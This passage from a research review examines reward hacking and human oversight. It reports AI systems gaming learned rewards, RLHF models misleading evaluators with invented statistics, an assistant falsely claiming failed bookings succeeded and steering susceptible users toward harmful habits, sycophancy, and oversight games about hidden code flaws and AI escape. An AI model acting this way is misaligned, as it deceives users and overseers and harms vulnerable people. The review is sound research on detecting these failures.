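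Researchers disagree about whether to test scorers on the optimized system's own outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that a scorer's accuracy can mislead if it is measured on prompts and outputs unlike those seen in the system's training. Wen and colleagues drew test answers from the model they went on to optimize, and this did not consistently improve predictions of the optimized model's quality. But those answers came from the model before optimization, so they would not show how well a scorer judges the outputs that a strong search eventually reaches.

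### When a search can guarantee a gain

Bakshi and Bose also worked out how hard a planner can search if it knows only how widely the scorer's errors vary across its candidates. Their result builds on the inequality behind the chi-squared penalty. Write σ for the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the candidates, S for the standard deviation of the scores, and s for the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Errors can then inflate the average score by at most σs, so

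true gain ≥ gain in score − σs.

The same inequality limits the gain in score to Ss, so the guaranteed gain is at most (S − σ)s. If σ is at least as large as S, no search guarantees any improvement, and the safest choice is to weight all candidates equally. If σ is smaller, the best guarantee comes from weighting each candidate in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and searching just hard enough that λs = σ.

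Suppose S is 1 and σ is 0.5, so the score and true return have a correlation of about 0.87. The best of 256 candidates typically scores about 2.8 above average, but putting all the weight on it makes s about 16, so the guarantee is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16, or −5.2. Spreading the weight over the best half makes s equal to 1 and raises the average score by 0.8, which guarantees a gain of 0.3. Both figures assume the worst case, where the errors fall on exactly the candidates the planner favours. With ordinary noise, the top candidate would usually be a good choice. The guarantee is useful to an engineer who suspects that the top plans may have bad drains.

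The researchers checked the rule at 2,042 moments in the simulations, using the true spread of errors. It never chose worse than equal weighting, and it improved the true return by an average of 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations, depending on the setting. Hard search usually gained more on average, but at its worst moments it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to hit such a moment. The guarantee covers each choice separately, but not the positions that a series of choices leads to.

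### Which fixes worked

In practice nobody knows σ. Bakshi and Bose tried estimating it from the disagreement among five scorers, but the estimate was too low by a factor of up to 2.8 because scorers trained on the same comparisons share mistakes. They then had 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates ranked by true return and counted how often the scorer ordered a pair the same way. If it agrees on a share c of the pairs, its estimated correlation with true return is sin(π(c − ½)). Agreement on 75 per cent gives a correlation of 0.71. If the scorer agrees on half or fewer, the estimate is zero or negative, and the planner should not search.

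| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, program | Drawer, person | Plate, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, one scorer | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, five scorers with a penalty for disagreement | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Search strength calibrated from 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The ensemble of five scorers fixed the planner's failure on the drawer task when a program had made the comparisons. The planner was moving the arm into positions that no training clip covered, and the scorers disagreed there. The ensemble helped little on the walking tasks, and when humans had made the comparisons, the planner using the ensemble opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

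The calibrated search was the safest. On the drawer and plate tasks, it succeeded in every run and kept between 86 and 94 per cent of the cloned policy's return, though running the cloned policy alone would have done better on both. It was safe largely because it searched less, and with the human-labelled scorer it never searched. Calibration brought some gain on hopper, but its caution gave up some of the available gain on the window task.

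Calibration can also fail when a person's rankings replace the true reward. When one of the researchers ranked 100 of the planner's pairs, the rule allowed too much search against the scorer trained on his earlier comparisons, and the planner opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked the pairs, the planner hardly searched and succeeded every time. Part of the problem was that both people called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, so only the easy ones counted. Correcting for ties brought the first researcher's result back to 10 out of 10. The correction doesn't help if the person and the scorer make the same mistake, because their agreement then looks like accuracy.

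New comparisons of the planner's own behaviour helped most. The researchers used half of their 500 comparisons on ordinary clips, let the planner search against the resulting scorer, and used the other half on clips of the planner's behaviour. Hard search on the drawer task then scored 834, up from 504. With the penalty for disagreement added, it scored 975 and opened the drawer every time. That beat the cloned policy and matched the result from a scorer trained on 2,000 ordinary comparisons.

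Gao and colleagues had predicted a benefit of this kind from their reinforcement learning formula. If developers cover the distance d in k rounds and train a fresh scorer before each one, every round covers d/k, and the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra βd log k comes from restarting the curve in each round, before it bends far down. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in each round, which was not tested. Like other repairs, new comparisons correct only the errors that the evaluator notices.

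### Flaws that spread while success rises

Average quality may be the wrong thing to watch, because it can rise while a specific failure also becomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the share of runs in which the robot failed at the task and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

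This could happen even if Robometer scored the right drawer higher than the wrong one. Suppose it gives 0.8 for opening the right drawer, 0.7 for opening the wrong one and 0.1 for doing nothing useful, and that most early attempts do nothing useful. Opening either drawer then scores well above average, so training makes both more common and useless attempts rarer. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning before training to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

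The standard accuracy check missed the problem because useless attempts made up most of the failures. A random success outscored a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but outscored a wrong-drawer run only 54 per cent of the time. The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, training with Robometer raised successes from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent and wrong-drawer runs from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent.

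A city could see the same pattern if it started with a system whose plans were mostly useless. Searching for plans that people approve of would produce more good repairs but also more plans with bad drains, and the city's records would show steady improvement until the bearings failed. Luo and colleagues removed the effect by rescoring each run on edited images that put every object the instruction did not name back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earned no credit. This needs no extra labels, but someone first has to notice that the robot is opening the wrong drawer.

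## Whether people notice flaws in work optimized for their approval

Luo and colleagues could stop their robots from opening the wrong drawer because they knew it was happening. Most of the other experiments on harder search used a simulator or a larger model to detect the damage. The city engineer can only read the plan and judge it herself, so much depends on how well people spot flaws in work optimized for their approval.

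### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether human evaluators notice such flaws in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who trained scorers on flipped labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training a language model against a reward model.

The researchers chose two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code that had to pass an average of 34 tests per problem. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements for the programming task, so they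 watched how people check code. The evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

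| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. With the first reward model, the evaluators' error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. The evaluators still used the full three minutes, and spent slightly longer than before on programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

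On the reading task, the trained model invented statistics and quoted selectively from the passage. It also argued consistently for its wrong answer, whereas the original model sometimes switched answers partway through. Some wrong programs passed all the tests an evaluator wrote for them. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their tests. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that students look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

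### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training program cut each one to fewer than 500. For roughly 87 per cent of the questions, the text that was left didn't contain enough information to find the right answer. The reward model wasn't given any of the passage. So the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and more persuasive wording was one of the few remaining ways to raise its reward.

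A rerun of the reading task used the general reward model, a newer language model that could process the whole passage, and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50. With the passages cut again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

This was one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, though they found that the training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that task. The original study's first author told them that withholding the passage from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen it either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

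The human results still bear on whether people notice flaws, because the evaluators had the passage and still accepted far more wrong answers once the model had trained for approval. The rerun undermines a different claim, that ordinary training leads a model to mislead people even when it could earn as much by being right. Good work earned more reward in the corrected setup. The city's planning system is closer to the original setup wherever a cheap flaw earns more approval than sound work, as the bad drains do.

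### Systems that know who is judging

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid evaluators from a product's own users, and accept that training on users' feedback has already misled people in real products. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had earlier trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

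In one setting, the assistant's ticket-booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, and some rated the assistant well for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the assistant learned to recognize them from how they described themselves and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

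Suppose sound advice earns a rating of 7 from everyone, while harmful encouragement earns 9 from the susceptible 2 per cent of users and 2 from the rest. Encouraging everyone averages about 2.1, but encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice averages 7.04. Training therefore favours the targeted policy over sound advice for all, but a developer who watches the average rating sees it rise by only 0.04.

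Williams and colleagues found that standard published tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) missed the harmful behaviour too. Scores often barely changed even when every user rewarded bad behaviour, and they didn't change at all when only 2 per cent did. The researchers attribute this to the narrow circumstances in which the harm appears. A general test contains few of the cues that trigger it.

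The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the published tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

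These users were simulations, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as support from real people, but that support is now weaker. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about a paid evaluator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that evaluators share. A planning system that always works with the same engineer is closer to the chatbot, because it could learn that engineer's particular weaknesses.

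### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made several other changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy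 in check.

OpenAI tested the update before release, and its standard evaluations looked good. It also compared a small number of users' ratings and usage of the new version with those for the old one, and these users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about changes in tone. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the ratings than to the testers' unease and released the update. It has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

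Some people noticed this flaw during testing and within days of release, so it was less hidden than the drains. OpenAI failed in how it weighed their judgement against approval from users. It didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the other changes, so it is uncertain how much of the damage came from optimizing for approval.

### Debate

Christiano proposed giving evaluators AI help to address their mistakes. The version that researchers have tested most is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Supporters expect lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie. To separate the effect of opposition from the effect of extra information, researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI system argues for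 an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that early results on debate were mixed. Short debates didn't help judges answer questions about long passages. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question on their own.

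Two recent studies measured the same people before and after. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro and colleagues recruited people to judge statements about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as what became of supersonic airliners, and arranged for about half to start with the wrong general belief. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

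| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | 84.8% → 90.4% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

The single-adviser results in the study by Rahman and colleagues suggest that people may miss flaws in a plan when they hear only its author's arguments. Judges did favour the truth, and a correct adviser won over a judge who had started out wrong 75 per cent of the time. But when a wrong adviser argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge was still right at the end only 49 per cent of the time.

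Carro and colleagues report a large gain for debate, but some of it may reflect the low starting point. If a debate only made misinformed people unsure, they would guess, and accuracy would rise from 41 towards 50 per cent. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that size the 57.6 per cent reached after debate isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining people's verdicts worked better. When groups voted after reading the debate, with more weight for confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Group discussion added no further gain. Individuals who were at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, but such judgements were little more than a quarter of the total. An engineer who approves only what she feels sure about would therefore do better than one who has to decide every time, but she would still make many mistakes.

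The gain was unreliable when the judges were AI models. GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though Claude's decline could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered members gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave in more often when they were wrong. These results matter for any scheme that relies on weaker AI systems to check stronger ones without people.

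Neither of these studies trained the debaters to win, and such training could teach them to exploit the judge's blind spots. Carro and colleagues summarize the evidence. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training by debate led to less exploitation than standard training on AI feedback did. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed theoretically that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors. Training by debate therefore seems to reduce exploitation without eliminating it.

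### Advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong

Other experiments give the evaluator an AI's assessment of the work. The average result depends heavily on how often the AI is right, so it is more useful to compare the cases where it was right with those where it was wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested ways of helping people on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence and was wrong more often than right. One form of help, showing people the model's answers directly, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw the AI's judgement with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing them two contrasting AI outputs seemed to reduce this effect, which fits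 the results on debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help people who have already seen the output of an AI they know to be usually right.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better result for legal work, in cases that a court decides against someone who hasn't responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided reviewers got right. On most legal requirements, reviewers and the assistant did better together than either did alone. One likely reason is that reviewers can check the case file to see whether a requirement has been met.

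Experiments on AI assistance have mostly tested it on ordinary mistakes. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few had tested it on subtle errors that mislead people, which are the kind that optimizing for approval tends to leave behind.

### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" who tries to get past it, and give each player a rating on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating in the game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

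1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. A player's rating in a particular game rises with its general ability, but how fast it rises differs from game to game, and it can stay flat for players who are too weak to play at all or too good to improve.

One study had AI models play four games. In debate, more able judges did better and more able debaters did not win more often, which is encouraging for oversight. In a game about hiding flaws in code, more able attackers won more often, mainly because more of their flaws worked, not because the flaws were harder to spot. The other two games were Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden killer, and a war game about an AI trying to escape from a company.

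Engels and colleagues also considered supervision in stages, which resembles Christiano's plan to strengthen the agent and the evaluator together. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted system for the next check. Suppose the final system is 400 points more able than the first overseer, skill in the game rises point for point with ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. A single check succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Two checks with a gap of 200 points each succeed 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four checks, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 per cent of the time because there are more chances to fail.

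With the slopes they measured and a gap of 400 points, oversight with the best number of stages succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the code game and 9.4 per cent in the war game. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guesses between two debaters is right half the time. No people took part, and general ability was measured by a public ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots. The calculation is most useful for showing how much success depends on the overseer's built-in advantage in a given task, which nobody has measured for bridge plans.

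### AI that out-persuades experts

In June 2026, researchers from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the conversations, an AI system or a human tried to change someone's view on a UK policy issue. The human persuaders included debating champions who had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, people could give away part of a £1 bonus after a conversation, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

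The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was inaccurate.

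This is a reason not to rely on an engineer's impression of a long, fluent proposal, and it suggests that a city might benefit from limiting how much a planning system can write. It doesn't show that the engineer would approve a bad plan. The people in the study were giving opinions on political questions with no agreed correct answer, nobody was arguing the other side, and they had no professional duty to check what they read. An engineer can take a week, ask a colleague and look at the drawings.

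The AI's effect on people's views had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again in September 2026, five to ten months later. This is less reassuring when people are approving plans, because a plan only has to convince the engineer on the day she signs it.

### Answers and plans

In most of these experiments, the researchers could count people's mistakes because they already knew the right answers. The passage determines the correct answer to a reading question, and tests show whether a program works. Mistakes in judging a bridge plan are harder to count, because damage such as ruined bearings can take years to appear.

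Some of what the engineer needs to know is still written down, as in the reading task. A drawing shows where a drain discharges, and a textbook explains what salt does to steel. The studies of debate and legal review suggest that an AI opponent that raises these points would often, but not always, help her. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without hidden information helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If neither debater knows that the drains matter, neither will raise them in a debate about the plan.

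The programming task is closer to approving a plan, because the students judged something that would later have to work. They could run the programs first, which the engineer can't do with a bridge, but they still accepted nearly half of the faulty ones after the model was trained for approval. The ten-minute limit probably explains part of this. Experts with more time might do much better, but none of these studies tested that.

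In Williams and colleagues' study, simulated users rated the assistant before they saw the consequences of its advice. OpenAI blamed its own focus on short-term feedback for a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In both cases, users could judge how the advice felt but not yet what it would lead to. Neither case measures how well a careful reviewer can foresee consequences when that is her job.

Most of the experiments also made people choose between one right answer and one wrong one. The engineer can reject every plan, which protects her if she is willing to do so. But she may face two polished plans with no obvious difference between them, as the people who ranked the robot planner's movements often did.

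A city could test its reviewers on plans for old bridges whose bearings it has since inspected, withholding the inspection results until the reviewers had judged the plans. This would directly measure how well they predict a plan's results, and the city could compare reviewers with and without an AI critic. But the contractors who drew up those plans did not search for the version reviewers were most likely to approve. To learn how well reviewers judge a plan selected for their approval from 10,000 candidates, the city would need to build some of the selected plans or rely on a simulator whose errors the search had not already exploited.
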